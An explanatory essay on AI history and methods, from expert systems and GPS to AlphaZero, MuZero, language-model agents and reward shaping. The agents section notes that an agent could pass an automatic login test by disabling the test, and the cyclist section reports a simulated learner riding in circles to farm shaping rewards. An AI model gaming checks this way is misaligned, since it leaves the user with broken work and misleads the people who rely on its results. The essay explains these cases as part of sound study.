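MYCIN probably performed about as well as good specialists on this narrow task. Ten cases are too few to rank it above the best specialist, who finished two ratings behind. The statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers doesn't settle that ranking either, because they included a student who scored 30%. MYCIN also relied on people to examine the patients and write down the findings. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept such a program and whether it would improve patients' care, and MYCIN never went into routine use.

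### R1

R1, later renamed XCON, did go into routine use. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Someone had to check that each order was complete and work out where every part would go. In *R1* (1980), John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University describes the 772-rule program he built to do this for one model, the VAX-11/780. DEC sold 420 components for this machine, about 180 of which were bundles of the others. Even if customers could order at most one of each of the remaining 240, there would be $2^{240}$, or about $10^{72}$, possible orders.

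R1's interpreter works forwards. Its working memory starts with the components on the order. In each cycle, the interpreter finds all the rules whose conditions hold, picks one and carries out its actions, which change the memory and so make other rules applicable. It stops when no rule applies. An average order took about 1,050 cycles.

One of R1's rules puts an available power supply into a cabinet next to a module that needs one. But if the module is a unibus adaptor, it also needs a particular voltage regulator. A second rule therefore repeats the first rule's conditions, also requires a unibus adaptor and an available regulator, and installs both the power supply and the regulator. A third rule adds a regulator to the order if none is available. When a general rule and a more specific version of it both apply, the interpreter picks the specific one, so the original rule can stay as it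 is and its author doesn't have to foresee the exceptions.

R1 did very little search. McDermott had expected it to propose arrangements and test them, but he found that it almost never had to undo anything if it placed the parts in the right order and considered enough information at each step. The main exception was fitting modules into boxes with limited space and power while keeping them close to an ideal sequence. No one knows a general way to do that without search, so R1 tested an arrangement and, if it failed, relaxed the sequence or added a box. The first arrangement worked on 18 of 20 sample orders.

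In late 1979, six experts checked R1's results for 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC began using R1 regularly in January 1980, and by 1986 the program had processed about 80,000 orders with a reported accuracy of 95–98%. DEC claimed that it saved the company around $40 million a year, according to course notes from the University of Auckland. Another common estimate is $25 million, and the gap suggests that nobody measured the saving very precisely.

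### How R1 grew

According to McDermott's *R1: The Formative Years* (1981), the first version of R1 had about 250 rules in April 1979 and could configure simple orders correctly. McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750 rules, and he was surprised that special situations had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

DEC's experts could recognise exceptions to their rules when they saw them, but couldn't list them on demand. They described their work in the form "do y, unless z", and McDermott pressed them for every "unless". They assured him that he had everything relevant. Then they saw what R1 did with a real order and asked how it could have done such a thing. The missing condition usually seemed obvious once they had explained it.

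The 1979 testing had not found all the gaps either. Between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders. Wrong or missing rules accounted for about two-fifths of those reports, which suggests that R1's rules failed on around one order in six. The rest came from errors in the parts database, typing mistakes in the orders, and people who mistakenly thought there was a problem. McDermott concluded that R1 had still seen only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

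But the number of rules is a crude measure of knowledge. In the first half of 1980, McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in a newer version of its programming language. The new program had only 500 rules but could do more than the old one. About 100 of the old rules had checked whether a subtask was finished, and another 50 had fetched data that the new program could get more simply. The team eliminated 150 more by removing repetition, finding generalisations and simplifying R1's methods. By December, R1 had 850 rules. About 100 of the 350 additions filled gaps that the problem reports had revealed, and the rest gave R1 new abilities, such as arranging the cabinets in the customer's room.

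*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, which is around 12 every working day. The program still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new language designed to make maintenance easier. Some of the rule changes were unavoidable, since DEC kept bringing out new products and any method would have needed information about them. But the rules were also hard to maintain because a change to one could affect when others applied.

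### The qualification problem

The difficulty that DEC's experts had with "unless" is what McCarthy called the qualification problem. A rule about the everyday world is correct only under conditions that nobody can list completely.

The rule "if you want to start the car, turn the key" fails if the battery is flat or the tank is empty. If we add those conditions, the rule still fails when the key belongs to another car, when mice have chewed through the wiring, or, in McCarthy's example, when there is a potato in the exhaust pipe. A mechanic could always add more conditions, and checking them all before every drive would take too long to be practical.

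The exceptions also interact. You can start many manual cars with a flat battery by rolling them down a hill, but not if the tank is also empty. Twenty possible faults make 190 pairs, and some pairs need instructions that neither fault needs alone. This undermines the saving in the MYCIN example, where each finding had a separate rule.

McCarthy's remedy was to give the rule a single catch-all condition, so that it reads "turning the key starts the car unless something is abnormal." The system assumes that nothing is abnormal until it has evidence otherwise. People can add facts about flat batteries and potatoes later, without rewriting the rule. R1 did something similar, but more crudely, by applying the more specific rule first. Both methods let a system act without a complete list of exceptions, but it still can't account for an exception that no one has entered.

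A goal-directed process has this problem too, since its world model can leave out the fact that batteries can go flat. But someone has to add the missing fact only once, and a planner can then use it for a trip to the airport or a school run. Per-case rules would need a separate exception for each trip.

### The case for knowledge

The builders of expert systems thought general methods had been tried and had turned out to be weak, so they did not see their own rules as a poor substitute. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) defines intelligence as the power to find an adequate solution quickly in what looks like an immense space of possibilities. According to its knowledge principle, a program performs a complex task well mainly because of what it knows about that particular task.

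Their best evidence was Dendral, a program that took a molecule's formula and some measurements from a chemist and proposed how its atoms could be connected. For C₂₀H₄₃N, the limits of three-dimensional space alone left 42,867,912 candidate structures. The number of bonds that each kind of atom can form cut this to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum, which shows the weights of a molecule's fragments, reduced it to 1,284,792, and basic chemical principles reduced it to 1,074,648. Adding rules for interpreting another measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, left one structure.

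Lenat and Feigenbaum point out that in 1965 you could talk to the chemists who solved such problems routinely, and that the alternative was a machine 43 million times faster. Like Schoppers, they regarded much of this knowledge as stored search. R1 fits this view too. McDermott noticed that novices who configured computers often had to undo their decisions, and that experienced people did so less.

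Dendral is itself a goal-directed process. It generates candidate structures to find one that fits the measurements, and it uses the chemists' rules, which apply to any molecule of a suitable kind, to decide which candidates to ignore. The example is persuasive evidence that a general method can be hopeless without specific knowledge and nearly effortless with the right knowledge, but it doesn't show that per-case rules can replace the method. Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" later drew nearly the opposite lesson from the history of AI, favouring general methods that exploit more computing power.

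Lenat and Feigenbaum also estimated that, for many useful jobs, 50 to 1,000 rules would make a program competent, and the same number again would take it much of the way to the level of a top expert. PUFF, which interpreted lung function tests, had only 55. But R1 needed twice as many rules for special situations as for its basic task, and XCON eventually grew to several times the upper figure of 1,000. The estimate seems about right for a narrow, stable job, but much too low for one that keeps growing.

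### Cyc

Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that expert systems were brittle. These programs performed very well within their subject but could give absurd answers just outside it. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body had measles. A person who runs out of specialist knowledge can fall back on common sense, such as the fact that only living things get diseases, or reason from something similar in another field. Lenat and Feigenbaum called this the breadth hypothesis, and said they had less evidence for it than for the knowledge principle.

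They argued that understanding language requires the same common sense, and guessed that a writer can assume readers know many hundreds of thousands of everyday facts, or perhaps a few million. For example, the grammar of "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York" allows the statue to be flying, but readers rule this out because they know about statues and air travel.

Lenat had already begun to write them down in the Cyc project, which he started in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. A separate company, Cycorp, took it over in the mid-1990s. The aim was to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, in a logical language, until the program had enough of it to learn most of the rest by reading. Like MYCIN, Cyc combines its entries. In one of Lenat's examples, someone searches for a picture of a happy person, and Cyc offers one with the caption "a man watching his daughter take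 her first step". The caption doesn't mention happiness, but Cyc can infer it from general statements about parents, children and how people feel when someone they love achieves something.

General statements conflict unless someone limits their scope. For instance, "there are no vampires" conflicts with "Dracula is a vampire." Cyc's builders dealt with this by dividing its knowledge into contexts, called microtheories, each of which only has to be internally consistent. But they then also had to decide which contexts applied to a question.

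Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025) estimates that the project took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce about 30 million assertions, or roughly $7 per assertion. When Lenat died in 2023, Cyc still could not take over its own education. Liu concluded that it had failed as a route to general intelligence, although the company had stayed in business.

Cyc's thirty million assertions are about ten times the top of Lenat and Feigenbaum's estimate. The comparison is rough, because an assertion in Cyc may be smaller than one of the things they had in mind. They predicted that the program's abilities would change in kind beyond a certain threshold. No such change appeared in forty years of work, though no one can prove that 300 million assertions wouldn't have been enough. Language models have since learned much everyday knowledge from text, without anyone entering it as rules.

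### Where rules are still the right choice

People can check hand-written rules, an advantage that MYCIN's builders valued from the start. If a doctor asked MYCIN to justify its advice, it could display the rules it had used. A doctor who disagreed could identify the rule at fault, and a programmer could correct it.

Being able to inspect the rules matters most when the person affected by a decision has a right to know how it was made. France's tax administration, for example, calculates income tax with explicit rules, written in a programming language it designed for this purpose in 1990, and it has published these rules. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2021) reports that the published rules weren't enough to reproduce the official results, because the administration had held back another part of the program. The researchers could discover this gap because they were able to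 inspect the rest.

Tax also avoids much of the qualification problem, because the law itself defines the correct amount. Medical rules describe something that exists independently of them, so a patient can always have a combination of symptoms that no one anticipated. In tax, if the law doesn't mention an exception, there usually isn't one. But somebody still has to decide the facts before the calculation can start, such as whether two people really live together, and that may require an investigation and a court ruling.

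## What must a general goal-directed program still be given?

The General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon first developed in 1957, used the best known of the general methods that had disappointed the builders of expert systems. GPS kept its method for pursuing goals separate from its information about any subject, so the same program could work on logic and on puzzles. Newell and Simon explain in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, that many of GPS's basic mechanisms came from studying people who thought aloud while solving problems.

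### Means-ends analysis

In means-ends analysis, GPS compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks up an operator (an action, or a rule for changing the state) that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator's preconditions don't hold yet, meeting them becomes a new goal, and GPS applies the same method to it.

In their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*, Newell and Simon illustrate it with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance, and his car reduces distance. But the car won't start without a new battery, so getting one becomes a goal. A repair shop could fit one, but nobody there knows he needs it. That is a difference in information, which a telephone can reduce, so he calls the shop.

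GPS does this with three types of goal:

- To transform A into B, it compares them. If they differ, it creates a goal to reduce one of the differences, and then another to transform the result into B.
- To reduce a difference, it looks up a suitable operator and creates a goal to apply it.
- To apply an operator to A, it checks whether A has the form the operator requires. If so, it produces the new expression. If not, it creates a goal to reduce that difference first.

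Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, follows the program through a short logic problem in which GPS has to turn R·(¬P⊃Q) ("R, and if not P then Q") into (Q∨P)·R ("Q or P, and R").

| Goal | What GPS finds or does |
|---|---|
| 1. Transform R·(¬P⊃Q) into (Q∨P)·R | R is on the wrong side |
| 2. Reduce the difference in position | Finds the rule "A·B becomes B·A" |
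| 3. Apply that rule | Produces (¬P⊃Q)·R |
| 4. Transform (¬P⊃Q)·R into (Q∨P)·R | The left half has ⊃ where the goal has ∨ |
| 5. Reduce the difference in connective | Finds the rule "A⊃B becomes ¬A∨B" |
| 6. Apply that rule to the left half | Produces (P∨Q)·R, as the two "nots" cancel |
| 7. Transform (P∨Q)·R into (Q∨P)·R | P and Q are in the wrong order |
| 8. Reduce the difference in position | Finds the rule "A∨B becomes B∨A" |
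| 9. Apply that rule to the left half | Produces (Q∨P)·R |
| 10. Transform (Q∨P)·R into (Q∨P)·R | No difference remains |

For goal 2, GPS first finds the swapping rule for "or", rejects it because "and" joins the two halves of the expression, and takes the next version. At goal 5 it also checks that it has made progress. A programmer had ranked a wrong connective in one half as a smaller difference than wrong positions in the whole expression, so GPS continues. Each rule it selects fits immediately, so it never needs a step like the father's telephone call.

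### What people supplied

The general core of this version took about 4,700 words of computer memory (a word is a fixed-size unit of storage). The part for logic took another 2,100 words, and the part for a puzzle about missionaries and cannibals took 900.

For each subject, someone had to design a way to represent states and write down the operators. They also had to decide which kinds of difference matter, rank them, write a routine to detect them, and fill in a table of connections, which lists the operators worth trying for each difference. Newell's instructions for adding a new subject list eighteen items, including minor ones such as how to print an expression.

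The table of connections is a short list of if-then rules. One entry, "If the connective is wrong, try the rule that turns 'if … then' into 'or'", has the same form as a rule in MYCIN or R1. But its condition is a difference between the current state and the goal, so one entry can apply to any number of expressions and goals. The entries are only suggestions, because GPS tests an operator before using it and can try another. As in Dendral, hand-written rules did much to make a goal-directed process efficient.

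The representation matters at least as much. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. If we record which bank each person and the boat are on, there are $2^7 = 128$ situations. If we record only the number of missionaries and cannibals on the left bank and the position of the boat, there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32, of which 20 obey the rule about outnumbering. A person who chooses the second representation has already done part of the program's work. The computer scientist Saul Amarel analysed this puzzle to study how different formulations affect the efficiency of a program that solves it.

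Newell and Simon's lecture has a more extreme example. Someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard, leaving 62 squares, and asks whether 31 tiles can cover it if each tile covers two neighbouring squares. A program could spend an extremely long time trying arrangements. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each tile must cover one square of each colour, so the tiles cannot cover the board. No search is needed once somebody thinks of counting colours. Newell and Simon admitted that researchers did not yet know how a system could construct a suitable representation for itself.

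### Eleven kinds of problem

The widest test of GPS is in Ernst and Newell (1969), in *GPS*, a book based on earlier thesis research. They adapted the program to eleven kinds of problem:

- missionaries and cannibals, and a similar river crossing with a father and two sons
- the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs
- measuring out water with two jugs
- turning over three coins until they match
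- a monkey that has to move a box to reach some bananas
- the bridges of Königsberg
- symbolic integration in calculus
- proving theorems in logic
- analysing the grammar of sentences
- continuing a series of letters

The range is impressive for the 1960s, but most of the examples were easy. The Königsberg problem, to cross each of seven bridges exactly once, has no solution. Leonhard Euler proved this in 1736 by counting the bridges at each piece of land. Like counting colours on the chessboard, this is a step that a search through possible walks would never take.

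GPS stalled partly because a person had to formulate every new subject for it, and the program didn't get better at this with experience. Search also used up memory quickly. The 1963 version had about 16,000 words of working space and needed 100 to 150 for each goal, so it could hold at most about 160 goals before moving some to slower storage. A search that branches three ways at every step has 243 branches after five steps.

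Reducing differences can also lead in the wrong direction. In the standard solution to the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, four people have reached the far bank after five crossings, and two of them then have to go back. A program that had to get closer to the goal at every step would never find this solution. A person had to either choose better differences for the program to reduce or allow it to search more.

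Researchers' interests were changing too. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, dates a dispute over "power versus generality" to 1965–1975 and one over "search versus knowledge" to 1965–1980. He thought the second had produced an apparent paradigm shift. In 1976 Drew McDermott (not the John McDermott who built R1) complained that the General Problem Solver's grand name had caused needless excitement, and suggested "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

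### The heuristic search hypothesis

In their lecture, published in 1976, Newell and Simon kept search as part of a scientific theory of intelligence. The theory is about physical symbol systems, which are devices that store symbols, combine them into structures and change those structures. Newell and Simon believed that computers and people are both such systems. Their heuristic search hypothesis is that a physical symbol system solves problems by "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure".

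On this view, stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions. In chess, the test is easy because anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate. Generating moves is easy too, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves, so the player has to produce candidates and evaluate them.

A program can be more intelligent while searching less. To solve $AX + B = CX + D$, one program could try numbers until one fitted. Another could compare the equation with the form of a solution, find an unwanted $CX$ on the right and an unwanted $B$ on the left, subtract both, and divide by $A - C$. The comparison lets the second program go straight to the answer. Newell and Simon regarded this as the more intelligent process, and they thought that search becomes necessary where knowledge runs out.

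Knowledge can greatly reduce the amount of search a program needs. If a player considers $B$ moves at each turn and looks $D$ turns ahead, there are $B^D$ lines of play. Looking four turns ahead, considering three moves at each turn instead of 30 reduces the number of lines from 810,000 to 81. Newell and Simon reported that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, whereas some programs explored a million. They attributed much of a master's skill to recognising perhaps 50,000 patterns, each associated with suitable moves. Such knowledge helps only if good solutions follow some pattern, because no method could beat blind guessing if they were scattered at random.

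The lecture was too pessimistic about brute-force chess, which it described as much less promising than it had once seemed. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching more than 100 million positions a second. Twenty years later, the program AlphaZero played better with far less search because it had learned which moves deserved attention.

### AlphaZero

In 2018, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published results in *Science* for AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It uses a separately trained neural network for each game. Given a position, the network assigns each move a probability, which indicates how promising the move looks, and estimates the outcome as a number between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win).

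AlphaZero uses the network to guide a tree search. Starting from the present position, it repeatedly picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average estimated outcome after that move in the search so far, $P(a)$ is the network's probability for it, $n(a)$ is how many times the search has tried it, $N$ is how many times the search has visited the position, and $c$ controls how much the program explores. The first term favours moves with good estimated outcomes so far, and the second favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried.

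Suppose $c = 1.25$ and the search has visited a position 100 times. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 tries and an average outcome of 0.10, so it scores about 0.19. Move B has a probability of 0.1 and an average outcome of 0.05, but the search has tried it just five times, so it scores about 0.26. If no other move scores higher, the search tries B next. After three more tries with the same average, B's score falls just below A's, and the search returns to A.

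When the search reaches a position that isn't in its tree yet, it adds the position and uses the network's estimate of it to update the averages of all the moves that led there. It does this 800 times for each move during training. The program then chooses a move, favoring those the search tried most often.

At the start of training, the network's numbers are random, so its move probabilities and outcome estimates are useless. AlphaZero plays against itself and adjusts the network after each game. The move probabilities shift towards the proportions in which the search tried the moves, and the outcome estimates shift towards the actual result. Because the search usually improves on the network's initial output, learning to imitate it makes the network better, which in turn improves later searches.

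AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games on thousands of specialised processors. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Critics had complained that Stockfish played under poor conditions in DeepMind's first match, in 2017; this one used tournament-style time limits. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. AlphaZero also won 91% of its games against the shogi champion Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's previous Go program.

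In GPS's terms, the network replaced the table of connections and the ranking of differences. AlphaZero's designers did not specify which moves to consider in which kinds of position, or that a queen is worth more than a pawn. But they did give it the rules of the game, including which moves are legal, what position each move produces, when the game ends and who has won. They also provided the encoding of the board, the structure of the network, the search method and the training procedure, and adjusted the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

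### Learning the world model

The rules given to AlphaZero are a perfect world model, which a robot or a business doesn't have. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns its own model. One part of its network turns the current position or screen image into a set of numbers. Another part takes those numbers and a possible action, and predicts the next set of numbers and any immediate reward. A third part suggests moves and estimates the outcome, as in AlphaZero. MuZero can then search ahead using these predictions instead of the rules.

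MuZero trains its model only to predict rewards, good moves and outcomes. The model doesn't have to reproduce the board or the screen, so it can ignore details that don't affect those predictions, such as a decorative background. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a record for average performance on 57 Atari games.

MuZero still needed a game to practise on, either a real one or a program that simulated one, which responded to its actions and provided the score. People also specified the available actions. In board games, they supplied the legal moves for the current position, but not for the positions MuZero predicted while planning.

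The methods behind these landmark results have since spread. Stockfish's developers added a neural network for evaluating positions in 2020 and removed the hand-written evaluation in 2023, but kept their own style of search. DreamerV3, a later program that also learns a world model, collected diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples, though it received rewards for intermediate steps such as making a pickaxe.

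DeepMind's AlphaProof applied a similar approach to proof, GPS's original subject. It works in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, so the checker serves the same purpose as the rules of chess. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into Lean. In 2025, experimental language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems. They worked from the ordinary wording and wrote their proofs in prose, so nobody had to translate the problems first.

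### Goals in prose

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. The model proposes an action, such as running a command, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model stops or reaches some limit. A user can write "find out why customers can't log in, and fix it". Nobody has to list the possible differences between a broken login page and a working one, or connect each of them to a remedy, because the model has learned many such connections from text and from further training on tasks. They cover far more subjects than anyone prepared for GPS.

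But a goal written in prose gives a less exact test for success. GPS stopped when two expressions matched, and AlphaZero's games ended according to the rules. If the only check on the login page is an automatic test, an agent can pass it by repairing the page or by disabling the test. A person has to rule out the second option in the instructions, build a better check, or look at the result.

The following table shows where each part of the four systems comes from. "People" means that someone supplied the part for the task or the subject.

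| Part | GPS | AlphaZero | MuZero | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | People | People | People | People, in prose |
| Representation of situations | People | People supply the encoding, the network learns features | People supply the raw input, the network learns the rest | Mostly learned |
| Available actions | People | People | People | People supply tools, the model writes the commands |
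| Results of actions | People | People, through the rules | Learned from play | Learned from text and training, corrected by trying things |
| Which actions to try first | People | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Judging progress | People | Learned | Learned | Learned, with tests where people supply them |
| Method of search | People | People | People | Partly learned, within a loop that people supply |
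| Steps to the goal | Found by search | Found by search | Found by search | Found while working |

### "The Bitter Lesson" and Brooks's reply

Learning accounts for more of the table from left to right. Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that this is the usual pattern in AI, using examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Progress then levels off, and a breakthrough eventually comes from a general method that makes better use of growing computing power. Sutton identified search and learning as two methods that seem to improve indefinitely with more computation. He concluded that the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, and that researchers should build in only methods for discovering them.

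Chess supports Sutton's case for general methods less clearly than he suggested. Deep Blue relied on an enormous search, but its designers also gave it about 8,000 features for evaluating positions, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings. AlphaZero is stronger evidence because it won without that knowledge.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in an essay called "A Better Lesson", arguing that human ingenuity had moved to another part of the work. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard type of neural network for recognising images. Its designers build in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. If a network had to learn this for itself, Brooks wrote, the cost of training would rise by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the network's design and assemble its training data. He thought an honest comparison should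 include all this human effort and the cost of computing. He did not expect that cost to keep falling as quickly as before.

The evidence since then supports parts of both arguments. In 2020, researchers at Google tested the vision transformer, which has much less built-in knowledge about images than a convolutional network. It did worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on 1.3 million images, but matched or beat the best of them when first trained on about 300 million. So data and computation could replace the design that Brooks had defended, as Sutton would have predicted. But this took more than 200 times as many images, and people had to design the transformer and collect the images.

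Language models fit Brooks's description as well, and Sutton doubts that they are a good example of his lesson. Their developers no longer write grammar rules or tables of connections, but they choose the training text, write tasks and ways to grade the results, and build the harness. This work is more general than writing rules for R1, since one grading method can serve thousands of tasks.

The goal is the only thing people supplied in every column of the table, and more computation would not have removed the need for it in chess. The rules for moving pieces don't imply that a player should want to give checkmate rather than receive it. If someone had reversed the sign of AlphaZero's reward, it would presumably have spent its nine hours learning to get itself checkmated.

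## Must the intermediate goals be listed in advance?

A designer who has stated a final goal may want to add some intermediate goals. GPS derived its own by means-ends analysis, but a person who knows the subject can often name good ones immediately, and these can greatly shorten a search.

Suppose a robot has four possible actions and its goal is 20 steps away. There are $4^{20}$, or about $10^{12}$, sequences of 20 actions. If someone tells the robot which situations it should reach after 5, 10 and 15 steps, it has four targets, counting the final goal, each five steps after the previous one. It then has to try at most $4^5 = 1{,}024$ sequences for each target, or 4,096 in total, about 268 million times fewer.

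The designer doesn't have to be sure of the intermediate goals. With ten candidates for each of the three, there are 1,000 combinations, and a robot that tried them all would check about four million sequences. But if the right candidate isn't on the list, the robot may fail to reach a goal it could have reached.

Whether an intermediate goal is right depends on the situation. For a driver going from A to D in the four-junction town, "get to C first" is good advice until the road between C and B closes. After that, it leads to a slower route. In chess, winning the queen is usually worth the effort, but not if it lets the opponent give checkmate. A list that is right in every situation needs entries like "if you are here and want to get there, go to this place first", which are per-case rules. For the town with 1,000 junctions, a table giving one intermediate junction for every start and destination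 has 999,000 entries, as many as the table of turns.

### Goals that undo one another

Intermediate goals can also interfere with each other. The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, which Gerald Sussman described in the early 1970s. Blocks A and B are on the table, and C is on top of A. The robot can move one block at a time and must build a tower with A on B and B on C. The obvious intermediate goals are "A on B" and "B on C".

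If the robot starts with the goal "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B. But then it can't move B, because A is on top of it. It has to take A off, put B on C and put A back on B, which makes five moves.

Starting with "B on C" is worse. The robot puts B on C while C is still on A, so A is at the bottom of a stack of three. To get A onto B, it has to move B to the table, then C to the table, then A onto B. This undoes "B on C", and achieving both goals takes three more moves, for a total of seven.

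The shortest plan is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The first move works toward "A on B" by uncovering A, the second achieves "B on C", and the third completes "A on B". A robot that finishes one goal before starting the other can't find this plan, whichever goal it starts with.

A person who understands towers could add "C on the table" to the list and tell the robot to build from the bottom up. That works for any starting arrangement of the three blocks, and it is what the short blocks-world policy does. A planner can also work out the order from the descriptions of the actions. It first selects the three moves without ordering them, then checks which moves would block others. Putting A on B covers B, so the robot has to move B first. Putting B on C covers C, so the robot has to move C before that, which leaves only one possible order.

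### The cyclist that rode in circles

In reinforcement learning, designers have another reason to specify intermediate goals. A system rewarded only for reaching the final goal may almost never receive a reward at first, so it has little to learn from. Rewarding progress as well seems natural.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting point, according to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The cyclist earned a reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

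The same thing can happen with only three places. Suppose a cyclist can ride from S to a midpoint M, and from M either on to the goal G or back to S. The cyclist loses 1 point per move and earns 10 points for reaching G, which ends the trip. Each move of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, so the discount factor, $\gamma$, is 0.9. Riding straight to G is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times (10 - 1) = 7.1$ points. If the designer adds 5 points for every move from S to M, riding straight to G is worth 12.1 points, but riding back and forth between S and M forever is worth 16.3.

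### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is usually an estimate of how promising the situation is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

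Roughly speaking, the cyclist gains points for moving to a more promising place and loses them if it goes back. The best policy with this bonus is also the best policy without it, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

To prove this, take any trip through the situations $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$ and add up the discounted bonuses:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \cdots + [\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})].$$

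Each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum reduces to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The designer sets the potential to zero wherever a trip can end, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. If a trip never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ approaches zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The cyclist can't change where it started, so the shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking. This is true of every possible trip, so it is also true on average when outcomes are random.

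In the three-place example, let $\Phi(S) = 2$, $\Phi(M) = 5$ and $\Phi(G) = 0$. The bonus is then 2.5 for riding from S to M, −3.2 for riding back, and −5 for riding from M to G.

| Behaviour | Original reward | With 5 points for each move from S to M | With the bonus from potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to G | 7.1 | 12.1 | 5.1 |
| Back to S once, then to G | 3.9 | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Back and forth forever | −10.0 | 16.3 | −12.0 |

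The fixed 5 points reverse the ranking completely. The bonus from potentials takes 2 points, the potential of S, from every row.

Klassen points out that the ideal potential for a situation is the total reward that the best policy would earn from there. In this example, that is 7.1 at S and 9 at M. With these potentials, both correct moves score 0 and riding back scores −3.61, so the cyclist only has to look one move ahead. A designer who knew these numbers would already have solved the problem, but rough estimates can still help. AlphaZero's network learns estimates of this kind, which is why its search can evaluate a position without a list of positions worth reaching.

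Potentials can also represent a list of intermediate goals. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where the learner had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. For a trip of about 50 steps, their simpler potential started at −45 and rose by 10 with each flag. This substantially reduced learning time. The learner couldn't collect the same flag twice for extra points, because the situation included a record of which flags it already had.

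They also proved that any other kind of added bonus can change the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows more about the particular task has more freedom, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies. But the guarantee covers only which policy is best. Bad potentials can still slow learning so much that the system never finds that policy, and if the original reward was wrong, adding a potential-based bonus doesn't correct it.

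### How systems find their own intermediate goals

In their 1999 paper *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh provided a standard way to describe intermediate goals in reinforcement learning. They defined an option as a course of action that a system can choose as if it were a single action. An option specifies where it can start, what policy to follow, and how likely it is to stop in each situation. For example, "go to the doorway" can start anywhere in a room, follows the shortest path, and stops at the doorway.

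Sutton and his colleagues gave the example of a grid divided into four rooms. An ordinary planning method calculates the value of each cell from its neighbours, so information about the goal spreads one cell at a time. With options for reaching the doorways, it spreads one room at a time. The same options are useful for many destinations, but Sutton and his colleagues chose the doorways by hand.

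Özgür Şimşek and Andrew Barto showed in 2008 how a system could find the doorways by counting routes. If two rooms have 50 cells each and a single doorway between them, the cells form 4,950 pairs. In 2,500 of these pairs, the cells are in different rooms, so about half of the shortest routes go through the doorway. Far fewer go through an ordinary cell. A system with a map can therefore discover that the doorway matters before anyone gives it a destination.

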